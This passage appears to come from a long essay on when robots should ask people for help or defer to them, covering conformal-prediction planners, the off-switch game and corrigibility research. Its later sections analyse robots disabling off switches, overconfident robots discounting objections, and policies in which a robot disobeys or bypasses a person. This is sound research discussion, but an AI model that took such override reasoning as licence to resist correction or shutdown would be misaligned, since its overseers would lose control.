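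Designers can also create the problem by choosing varied examples to show the range of possible outcomes, as in the shipbuilding display. If outcomes at the packing station fall into four groups and the screen shows one clip from each, an accident with a 2% chance takes up a quarter of the screen. The worker needs its probability in figures next to the clip, such as "2 in 100", because she can no longer judge how likely it is from the number of clips.

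## When should an unsure robot ask a person?

Even with "2 in 100" displayed next to the clip, the worker has to notice it and decide whether to act on it. The arm could instead stop and ask her. She may know something that resolves its doubt, but she has to interrupt her work, and the arm stands idle until she answers.

Say the arm's favourite plan is right with probability p, and the worker gives the right answer with probability h. A wrong plan costs L, and a question costs Q in lost time and attention. Asking pays when

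(h − p) × L > Q.

If the arm is right 55% of the time and the worker 90%, the arm should ask her whenever a mistake would be more than about three times as bad as the interruption. If the arm is right more often than she is, asking her does harm even if it takes no time or effort.

The cost of a question also depends on when the last one came. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost C is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot measures its doubt about the person's goal by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one goal is certain and log n when n goals are equally likely. It asks when

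H > C × log n.

For the arm's four plans for clearing the bench (55%, 25%, 12% and 8%), H is 1.63 bits and log n is 2 bits, so the arm would ask once C fell below 0.82. This rule keeps a robot from asking people too often, but entropy ignores how serious a mistake would be, so a doubt between the rack and the trolley counts as much as an equal doubt between the rack and the bin.

### A threshold that comes with a guarantee

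Both rules work well only if the probabilities are accurate, and robot software often produces poor ones. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for deciding when to ask that tolerates badly calibrated scores. The system, KnowNo, plans with a language model and sets the threshold using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Much of the later work on robots that ask for help builds on KnowNo.

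1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter is that option's score.
3. Engineers have already run these two steps on N example tasks and marked the right option in each. For every example they calculate κ = 1 − (score of the right option), which is large when the model gave the right option little credit.
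4. They sort these values from smallest to largest. The one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ is the quantile q̂, where ε is the error they permit and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In a new task, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

With 19 examples and a permitted error of 15%, the position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th value is 0.80, the threshold is 20%, so the arm keeps "pack the boxes" (55%) and "move them to the rack" (25%) and asks the worker which was meant. If the 17th value is 0.70, the threshold is 30%, so the arm keeps only "pack the boxes" and starts packing without asking.

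The guarantee follows from counting. If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its own κ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It lands in the first 17 places with a probability of 17/20, or 85%, and in those cases the right option survives. In general,

P(the right option is kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

This argument doesn't require the scores to be calibrated. With a worse model, the robot asks more questions. On a set of kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues aimed for the right plan 85% of the time and got it 87% of the time with either of two language models, but the robot asked questions in 67% of tasks with one model and 86% with the other.

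The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set would make the threshold too high. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter ε, chosen so that the target holds for 99% of such sets. Labelling the examples took 1.5 to 4 hours.

For tasks with several steps, they gave each example the lowest score the right option received at any step, and used the resulting threshold at every step. With a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food had the right plan in 76% of 50 trials. It asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials.

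### What the guarantee leaves out

In the kitchen, a real robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the description given to the language model mentions the right objects.

New tasks must also resemble the examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this assumption is less plausible when a robot makes decisions in sequence. Treating a whole task as one example accounts for the links between its steps, but it doesn't help when a factory starts packing a different product. Even for familiar tasks, the promised success rate is only an average. If three quarters of a robot's tasks are easy and it succeeds in 95% of those but only 55% of the hard ones, it still meets a target of 85%.

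Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly, and they leave human error to future work. If the permitted error is 15%, the robot asks questions in 40% of tasks, and the person answers 10% of those questions wrongly, then wrong answers can cause another 4% of tasks to fail (0.40 × 0.10). Guaranteed success falls from 85% to 81%. The actual loss may be slightly smaller, since some wrong answers will occur in tasks where the robot had already ruled out the right option.

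To promise 85% success despite wrong answers, engineers would have to allow the robot fewer errors of its own, which would make it ask more often. If limiting its own errors to 10% made it ask in half of all tasks, wrong answers would add 5 percentage points and bring total failures back to 15%. This approach has a limit, because a robot that asked in every task would still fail in up to 10% of them from wrong answers alone.

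The 10% figure should be measured on the questions the robot actually asks. If the arm asks about the pills because glare hides the foil, a worker looking at the same photograph will probably do worse than she does on an average box. Her answer to "Which box did you mean?" is much more reliable, at least when she knows what she wants.

### Fewer questions for the same promise

A robot asks for help more often when its target success rate is higher. In household tasks simulated for *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), one small language model asked for help at a rate of 8.9% with a 90% target and 15.6% with a 95% target. Improving the model's confidence scores before applying the threshold can reduce the number of questions without lowering the target. *Introspective Planning* (2024) does this by having the model write an explanation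 of the task first.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead retrained the model to account for the threshold. During training, they penalised it when a wrong action passed the threshold along with the right one, which is when a robot would ask an unnecessary question. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95%, the robot asked questions on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary retraining. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41% to 50%.

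The benefit was larger at a target of 85%, where questions fell from 3.7% of steps to 1.0%, and it nearly vanished at 96%. With a target of 95%, both versions finished 98.7% of missions correctly, so they were probably asking more questions than the target required. These figures assume that the person always answers correctly.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts each outcome with a world model, and uses a language model to describe the outcomes. Conformal prediction then selects the descriptions that may fit the instruction. If one remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls and show it the movement, and later trains on the correction.

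A language model can easily miss that none of the movements fits the user's request. In one example, the user wants a block put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. The model tends to approve them when asked directly, so the researchers first have it list the possible meanings of the request, including that the user may be left-handed.

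When a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, people had to intervene during 6% of the time steps. They intervened during 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and during 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. However, the researchers counted a spoken question as one time step, no matter how long the person took to answer.

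### Asking only if the answer would change the plan

KnowNo asks whenever two options remain, even if the choice between them hardly matters. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a planner for search-and-rescue drones that asks only about doubts that affect the route. An operator might say, "Pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person", without saying where the medicine is. A language model gives each object a probability of being the intended one. If several objects have probabilities above a threshold, the drone compares their sizes or distances, or asks the operator.

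Once the target is clear, the planner searches for routes and notes which uncertain obstacles each route depends on. It ignores an obstacle that lies on no useful route. For the rest, it works out the cheapest order of questions with the formula

V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U| × λ₂ + expected V(s′)].

V(s) is the expected cost of the questions the drone still needs to ask when it knows s. U is the group of obstacles to ask about next, and s′ is what the drone will know after the answer. The cost of each question is λ₁ plus λ₂ for every obstacle in it. V is zero once only one route is possible. The tests used λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 1.

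For example, suppose the shortest route passes a fire and a net, and the drone can use it only if it can get past both. It has a 5% chance of getting past the fire and a 50% chance of getting past the net. Asking about the fire first costs 11, plus another 11 in the 5% of cases where the drone can get past the fire and must also ask about the net, for an average of 11.55. Asking about both at once costs 12, and starting with the net costs 16.5 on average. The drone should therefore ask about the fire first, and it usually won't need to ask about the net.

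Fang and colleagues tested the planner indoors with three spoken commands.

| Version | Successful flights | Questions per command | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 1 of 3 | 0 | 8.8 s |
| Asks about every doubt | 3 of 3 | 2.7 | 13.4 s |
| Asks about doubts that matter | 3 of 3 | 1.3 | 11.8 s |

The number of questions fell from 2.7 to 1.3, which is the reported 51.9% cut in interaction cost. In 25 simulated scenarios it fell by 57%, again with no loss of success. But the comparison was with a robot that asks about everything, which is easy to beat, and the paper doesn't compare the planner with KnowNo. Unlike KnowNo, the drone's planner takes consequences into account, but its designers chose its threshold by hand, whereas KnowNo sets its threshold from data. If the right box falls below the planner's threshold, the drone never asks about it.

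A second part of the system infers what a person is doing from their movement. Each unfinished task gets the weight

exp(−0.3 × d + c),

where d is the person's distance from it in metres and c is 1 if they are moving straight towards it, 0 if at right angles and −1 if directly away. A person who is 4 metres from one task and heading for it, and passes another 2 metres to the side, is going to the first with a probability of 60%. The software smooths these estimates over time. If the likeliest task needs two, the drone joins in, and otherwise it looks for something else to do.

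In the physical test, where the person drove a ground robot, this cut the time for a set of tasks by 25.4%, from 27.6 to 20.6 seconds. The baseline was a drone that ignored the person and always flew to the nearest unfinished task. The person also followed set patterns of behaviour, so the result shows that watching a partner works better than ignoring them, but not that watching can replace asking. The system either watches or asks, depending on the task. Fang and colleagues leave for later work a drone that watches first and asks when its guess becomes too uncertain.

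### Will the person be able to help?

Asking is also pointless when the person can't help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues took this into account in deciding when a robot should ask. Their robot explores unknown terrain, and a supervisor can help by marking a point on the map for it to go to. A neural network trained on simulated missions predicts how much ground the robot would cover alone and how much an intervention would add. The system mostly alerts the supervisor when the robot is predicted to cover little ground alone, and does so more often when an intervention is predicted to add a lot.

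Twenty people, mainly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. The robot raised no alerts in one session, and in another it followed a fixed rule, such as raising an alert after moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
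| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts led to significantly more exploration and less workload than either alternative, but trust did not differ significantly. Workload was highest in the session without interruptions. Participants said that without alerts they had to keep watching the robot, and that they most welcomed alerts when they were busy with the objects. The cost Q of a question can therefore be negative if people can stop checking on the robot because they know it will call them.

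Unlike KnowNo, this system doesn't guarantee success. But it learns from cases where a person's help didn't work, which KnowNo's calculation doesn't account for.

### Telling the robot before it has to ask

A robot needs to ask fewer questions if people can tell it in advance what they know and what they are unsure of. In *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) built the Uncertainty Expression System for this purpose. Users show a robot where an object might be on a map in one of three ways. They can mark points and set a percentage for each with a slider, paint a heat map that gets brighter the longer they hold the cursor in one place, or mark points and rank them from most to least likely.

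Twenty-eight people at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried all three. A robot had to put an umbrella into a colleague's bag, and each item could be in any of three places in an office.

| | Percentages | Painting | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 152 s | 141 s | 109 s |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| Corrections needed to get the order right | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Length of the robot's search (simulated) | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

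Ranking was significantly faster and easier to use than entering percentages, and gave about as accurate an order. Painting gave the least accurate order, because a brushstroke also spreads some probability over neighbouring places. Yet the simulated robot did no worse with the painted maps. Porfirio and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from searching around a likely spot instead of at a single point. No two methods differed significantly in search length.

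A ranking doesn't show how much more likely one place is than another. "Shelf first, desk second" can mean 90% and 10%, or 51% and 49%. In the second case, a robot standing next to the desk should look there first. The simulated robot could not use this information because its planner always visited places from most to least likely, so percentages could help only through the order they implied. Participants copied probabilities that the researchers had given them and that stayed on the screen, so the study measured how well people can enter a belief and gives little evidence about how accurate their own beliefs would be.

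### Can a robot tell that a person is unsure?

People who need help often don't ask for it. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 20 people working on a task with a robot showed signs of needing help 28% of the time. They took 2.1 minutes on average to ask after realising they needed help, and two never asked. Recognising these signs is the fourth step of the uncertainty loop, and a robot that did so could offer help sooner.

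*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes earlier attempts to detect robots' mistakes from people's reactions. One program detected the technical failures of a small humanoid from the head and shoulder movements of the person the robot was instructing. In a study with a robot arm, human observers spotted its mistakes most reliably by looking for confusion in people's faces. But confusion shows only that something is wrong. A frown could be about the pills, the arm's last movement or the meaning of its display.

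Brain signals recorded through electrodes on the scalp (EEG) give a more direct measure, though so far in experiments without robots. In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, a program learned to recognise errors in a visual task from people's EEG. It could then tell right answers from wrong ones when the same people compared the pitch of sounds, and predict their reported confidence. A signal that carries over between tasks is promising for a robot, which could hardly collect new training data for every job.

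The signal can also appear very early. *Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception* reports that people's confidence that they had seen a striped pattern could be read 265 milliseconds after the image appeared. It could be read even when the image contained only noise. A robot could use such a signal to tell how sure the worker feels, but it would still need her track record to tell how often she is right.

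A headset might also need adjusting to each worker, because people differ. *Effective connectivity predicts distributed neural coding of perceptual decision confidence* found that some brain regions were more active at high confidence on average across participants, but not in the participant whose data best fitted its model.

If the worker is seldom unsure, most of a detector's signals could be false, as with alarms for rare faults. If she has doubts about 10 boxes in 100, and the detector is right 80% of the time whether she is unsure or not, only 31% of the robot's offers of help would come when she is unsure. That may be acceptable if the robot offers help with a small light she can ignore, but not if it stops the line.

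### Asking strangers

A delivery robot on a pavement has no worker beside it to ask. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether passers-by at the University of Sydney would help one. They didn't want anyone to feel obliged, so their robot, a knee-high white box, didn't ask aloud. When it was "unsure", a pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open on top. Anyone who bent down to look saw a picture with the object in question highlighted, a short explanation and a request for help, and could answer aloud.

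Two researchers staged the robot's doubt by driving it by remote control up to a puddle with leaves in it and typing its replies. They ran the robot for 15.5 hours at three places on the campus, over nine days according to the paper, although the days it lists for each site add up to 11.

Few people took part. The first version stood outside a faculty building for 3.5 hours and was helped by eight individuals or groups. About 1,500 people passed in that time, estimated from the measured rate. The researchers then added a waving flag, which didn't clearly improve the response, and later a beep, which made more people look but hardly more people stop. In total there were 29 helping episodes, or about one for every 450 passers-by. The true share is somewhat higher, because the robot spent part of the time driving back to its starting point.

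Many of those who noticed the robot stared at it and kept walking, so a program that treated a long look as an offer of help would have been wrong about them. Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had noticed it and left. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine had understood that it was in difficulty, but five of them thought of it as somebody else's property and three felt unqualified to step in.

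Yu and colleagues emphasise that people who looked inside nearly always went on to help, but this is hard to judge from their figures because they counted an episode only if somebody helped. They contrast this with an earlier robot that asked pedestrians aloud for directions and got them from 36 people in roughly 100 attempts. That rate is far better for a robot that needs an answer soon, though some people may find a talking robot rude.

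Most of those who did help enjoyed it. Ten said the episode had made them trust the robot more, and one said it had made them trust it less, though a delay to someone else's parcel would not have affected them. Several believed their answer would help train the robot, but the robot did not learn from it.

In 23 of the episodes people told the robot what to do, usually that it could go ahead. In four they cleared the leaves away, and in two they pushed the robot forward. They were right that the puddle was safe, but that was easy to see. If the leaves hid ice or a deep hole, a stranger's confident "keep going" could be wrong, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. The robot would also have no record of that person's earlier answers to help it judge this one.

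## What should a robot do when it is unsure what the person wants?

What a person wants depends on her, unlike the depth of a puddle, and she usually knows it better than any robot. That seems a good reason to let her decide, though she may press the wrong button, misjudge where a plan will lead or change her mind, and a robot that has worked with her for months may predict her choices well. A robot that allows for this, unlike KnowNo, has to weigh its doubt about her answer against its doubt about its own guess.

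### Serving a goal the robot does not know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, a number that measures how well things go for the person. The reward depends on a hidden quantity, θ, that represents what she wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both can act in every round, and the robot treats her actions as evidence about θ. Its aim is always to make things go well for her, so a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring her coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

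The person has a reason to teach the robot, because both players gain when it learns. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she does the same here, a robot that assumes she is working alone learns only that she prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

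### Act, switch off or wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot should let itself be stopped by reducing the assistance game to a single decision. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative, and the person knows which, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot moves first and has three options.

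- It can act at once, which yields U. Disabling its off switch counts as acting at once.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose she always chooses rightly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot must choose before it knows U, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, because

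E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The proof is that max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking yields 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking yields 40.5, compared with 40 for booking at once. The benefit of asking shrinks as Rob becomes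 more certain, but it disappears only when there is no chance that Alice would refuse.

Waiting helps only if her choice is linked to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch-off to a lightning strike, which also gives the robot no information about what she wants.

### When the person can be wrong

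Now suppose that an action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A person with error rate e stops a good action, or allows a bad one, with probability e. Deferring to her yields

0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × e = 0.7 − e,

which is more than 0.4 only if e is below 0.3. If the robot is 95% sure, acting yields 0.9 and deferring 0.95 − e, so deferral pays only if e is below 0.05.

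| Robot's chance of being right | Person's error rate | Acting yields | Deferring yields | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Defer |
| 70% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.35 | Act |
| 95% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.93 | Defer |
| 95% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | Act |

Whether a robot should act or wait depends on how its doubt compares with the person's, so a less certain robot should sometimes act when a more certain one should wait. A robot with no doubt would never gain by deferring to someone who makes mistakes, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a general version of this result.

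Unequal stakes change how reliable the person must be for the robot to defer. If the robot is 95% sure but a bad action does 10 units of harm instead of 1, it should defer as long as the person errs less than about 34% of the time. In Neth's second hotel example, the stakes favor acting without asking. A booking that Alice wants is worth 45 on average and an unwanted one loses only 5, so a mistaken refusal is much worse than a mistaken booking. Rob should ask only if her answer misleads him less than about 1.2% of the time, even though he is wrong about the hotel 10% of the time.

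People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1, she makes the wrong choice 27% of the time when U is 1 or −1, but only 5% of the time when it is 3 or −3. The formula suits someone who understands the decision. It doesn't suit the paper's own example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who can't tell a serious fault from a trivial one. The car is nearly certain what it should do, its passenger is a poor judge, and a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

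In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its doubt matched the evidence. Designers could try to make a robot safer by programming it with more doubt than that, so that it defers more often, but the extra doubt made the simulated robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with little idea of what the person wants can still wait for approval, but it will often propose the wrong action.

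### Following orders that look mistaken

A robot can learn more about what a person wants from many of her orders than from any one of them. If a worker has told the arm 19 times to put glass bottles on top and then once tells it to put them underneath, the arm could reasonably treat the last order as a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses all of a person's orders so far to infer what she wants, then does what would suit her best. They proved that, with a correct model of her, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Its whole advantage comes from the orders it disobeys, and the two robots do equally well throughout only if she never errs.

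In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions in each round and obeyed less as it learned more. It eventually gained most with people who made many mistakes, but those gains took longer because these people's orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

Some errors in a robot's model of a person do more harm than others. If the robot misjudges how often she errs, it will still choose the same actions if it uses maximum likelihood, a simple method that picks the preferences that would make her orders most probable. A wrong error rate changes how strong those preferences appear but not which action they favour. The theoretically best robot also uses its prior beliefs about her, and the assumed error rate determines how much weight it gives her orders against those beliefs. Misjudging the rate can therefore change its actions.

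A robot does worse if its model leaves out something the person cares about. If a robot arm's software can represent only "faster is better" or "slower is better", medium speed is never the single best choice, so an order for it always looks like a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

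They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, even when it calculates that another action would be better, and checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the only order it ever received. With the right features, a maximum-likelihood robot should follow almost any single order. If it often wouldn't, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. But the simulated people made the kind of random errors built into the robot's model, and real people also make systematic ones.

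Repeated decisions also change what an instruction to switch off means. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider a robot with 100 rounds ahead of it and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to switch off. With 99 rounds left, a robot that maximises her total reward would stay on and propose the other action. They suggest giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects a proposal without ending the work, so that an order to switch off would mean that nothing else is worth trying.

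Long plans are also a problem because people judge them less accurately than single steps. The robot could ask about every step instead, but few people would keep using a robot that asked permission to pick up each mug. In the discussion under the article, Gleave prefers a robot that asks only when it is really in doubt, provided its doubt is calibrated.

### When each side knows something the other does not

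In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a software assistant has a piece of code for deleting a person's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

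| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint policy sometimes bypasses her even though she makes no mistakes and both want the same thing.

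Garber and colleagues prove that whichever side knows everything the other knows can safely make every decision. However, giving the person more information can make it best for the robot to defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant's best policy is always to wait for her decision. If she sees the full number, the best average value rises from 1 to 1.33, and the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. When it does ask, she can infer that the code is of the other type, which she needs to know to avoid the one disastrous combination.

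Communication can remove the problem. If the assistant tells her which type of code it has, she can identify both good combinations, and always waiting yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than any policy without messages. This is a good reason for uncertainty displays to show what the robot has observed, not just how sure it is. The arm could show the worker its photograph of the foil for her to combine with the weight of the box in her hand.

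However, the messages have to be rich enough. With a limited set, adding one more possible message can turn an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does. The proofs also assume a single round, answers that take no effort and a person who reasons perfectly, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. In a related result, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an assistance-game robot shuts down when it should under conditions that include the robot knowing what the person has observed, which rules out an arm that can't feel the weight of the box.

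### Confidently wrong

The robot compares acting with deferring using its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose it estimates 95%, but it is right about what people want only 70% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting yields 0.90 and deferring yields 0.85, so it acts. Acting actually yields 0.40, while deferring would have yielded 0.60.

Hearing the person's objection may not correct an overconfident robot. Suppose the robot starts 95% sure that an action is right, when 70% would be accurate. Multiplying its 19-to-1 odds by the 1-to-9 odds that an objection is mistaken leaves it 68% sure that it was right. If it had started at 70%, it would be 21% sure. A robot that estimates the person's error rate from such disagreements will attribute most of them to her mistakes, raise its estimate and defer even less the next time.

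The robot's estimate of the person's error rate can also be wrong. The robot that is right 70% of the time, and knows it, will act if it believes she errs 35% of the time. If her true rate is 10%, it loses 0.20 per decision by not deferring. If it instead believes her rate is 10% when it is really 35%, it defers and loses only 0.05. With these numbers, the robot loses less by trusting her too much than by trusting her too little.

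A programming mistake can remove a robot's reason to listen to the person. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so its software assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. This robot is properly unsure which case it is in, but the risky action looks better in both, so no order can change its choice, and an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it.

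Carey shows that a separately wired shutdown command helps. The person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the points where the switch works. Even so, engineers can check a small shutdown module far more thoroughly than everything a robot assumes about people.

Neth makes a related objection. The appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to write down exactly what people want, because a doubtful robot would defer. But if a person's answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its starting probabilities, which may be just as hard to get right. One reply is that a robot should override an answer that is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this when the starting probabilities are reasonable, but a robot with strange ones would also override answers it considered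 probably mistaken.

He also distinguishes listening from deferring. In the second hotel example, if Alice's answers misled Rob 2% of the time, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. A robot can ask every time and never change its plan, so the number of questions it asks is a poor measure of how much control people have.

Sometimes the fault is in how the robot interprets people's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. To get the shape she wants, the person must put the next block at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top would be equally good.

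A robot that assumes the person acts as if she were alone treats a block at the side as only twice as likely under her intended shape as under the other. Seeing the block there raises the robot's probability for her shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot completes the wrong shape. The same happens whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, whatever she does with her block.

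The robot should assume that she chose her move to show which shape she wants. If she wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side suggests she wants this one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough if every goal has an action that can single it out, and they confirm it in a block-building example. But people may not choose their moves so carefully. Someone who wanted the other shape but put the block at the side without thinking would now get the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this robot at least responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

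### Tests with people

People seem to choose actions that inform a robot. In a user study in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants worked with a robot towards a recipe that only the participant knew. They succeeded more often with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that assumed they acted as if alone, and they generally preferred the robot that expected teaching. Many said they had behaved much the same with both. One had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with both robots.

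The largest test so far used a software assistant instead of a robot. In *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), people built houses in the game Minecraft with an assistant that could not see the plan. The task had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with at most a few dozen in earlier assistance games. Each correct block earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, so a block was worth placing only if the assistant was more than 50% sure it was correct.

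A standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the person's next actions and the value of each block, and used a search program to plan with those predictions. Working with a simulated builder, the new assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's own actions from about 200 to 158.

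The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and a player broke one block, it removed the other blocks at that height. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole wall, as it should under the theory of assistance games.

Both studies support the idea of learning goals from behaviour, but neither gave the robot or assistant a choice between obeying a person and overruling her. The thresholds for deferral are still based on calculation and simulation.

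### A right to be asked

A care robot helps a man dress. Suppose the robot is right 95% of the time about which shirt he will be glad he wore, and he is right 80% of the time. With the earlier payoffs, the robot's choice yields 0.90 and his own yields 0.75. Many people would still say he should pick his own shirt.

The model can account for part of this objection. If choosing for himself is worth v to him, deferring to him yields 0.75 + v, and he should choose whenever v is above 0.15. With v = 0.25, he would keep the choice however accurate the robot became. But a man who errs 40% of the time and values the choice just as much would lose it to the same robot, because deferring to him yields 0.95 − 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.80, which is below the required 0.90. Accuracy therefore still matters, and the people most likely to lose their say are those whose judgement is failing.

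A firmer approach makes deference a rule instead of deriving it from the robot's doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obeying human commands and preserving people's access to the off switch above the task itself. The robot then doesn't have to calculate whether to yield, so it can't get that calculation wrong. In the shirt example, the rule loses 0.15 per morning, which seems small for a shirt but would be far too much for the toddler in the car. The paper also proves that being correctable and doing good on average are logically independent, so a robot that always yields still needs people who give it sensible instructions.

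The person may also have no fixed wish for the robot to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games model the robot as unsure which utility function a person has, but assume she has one. If she has never weighed speed against safety, asking her prompts her to form a preference more than it reveals one. An error rate for her answer then has little meaning, because she had no earlier preference for it to match. This seems to me the strongest reason to consult people even when a robot predicts them well. It applies more to how a factory should trade speed against safety than to which of two boxes someone meant.

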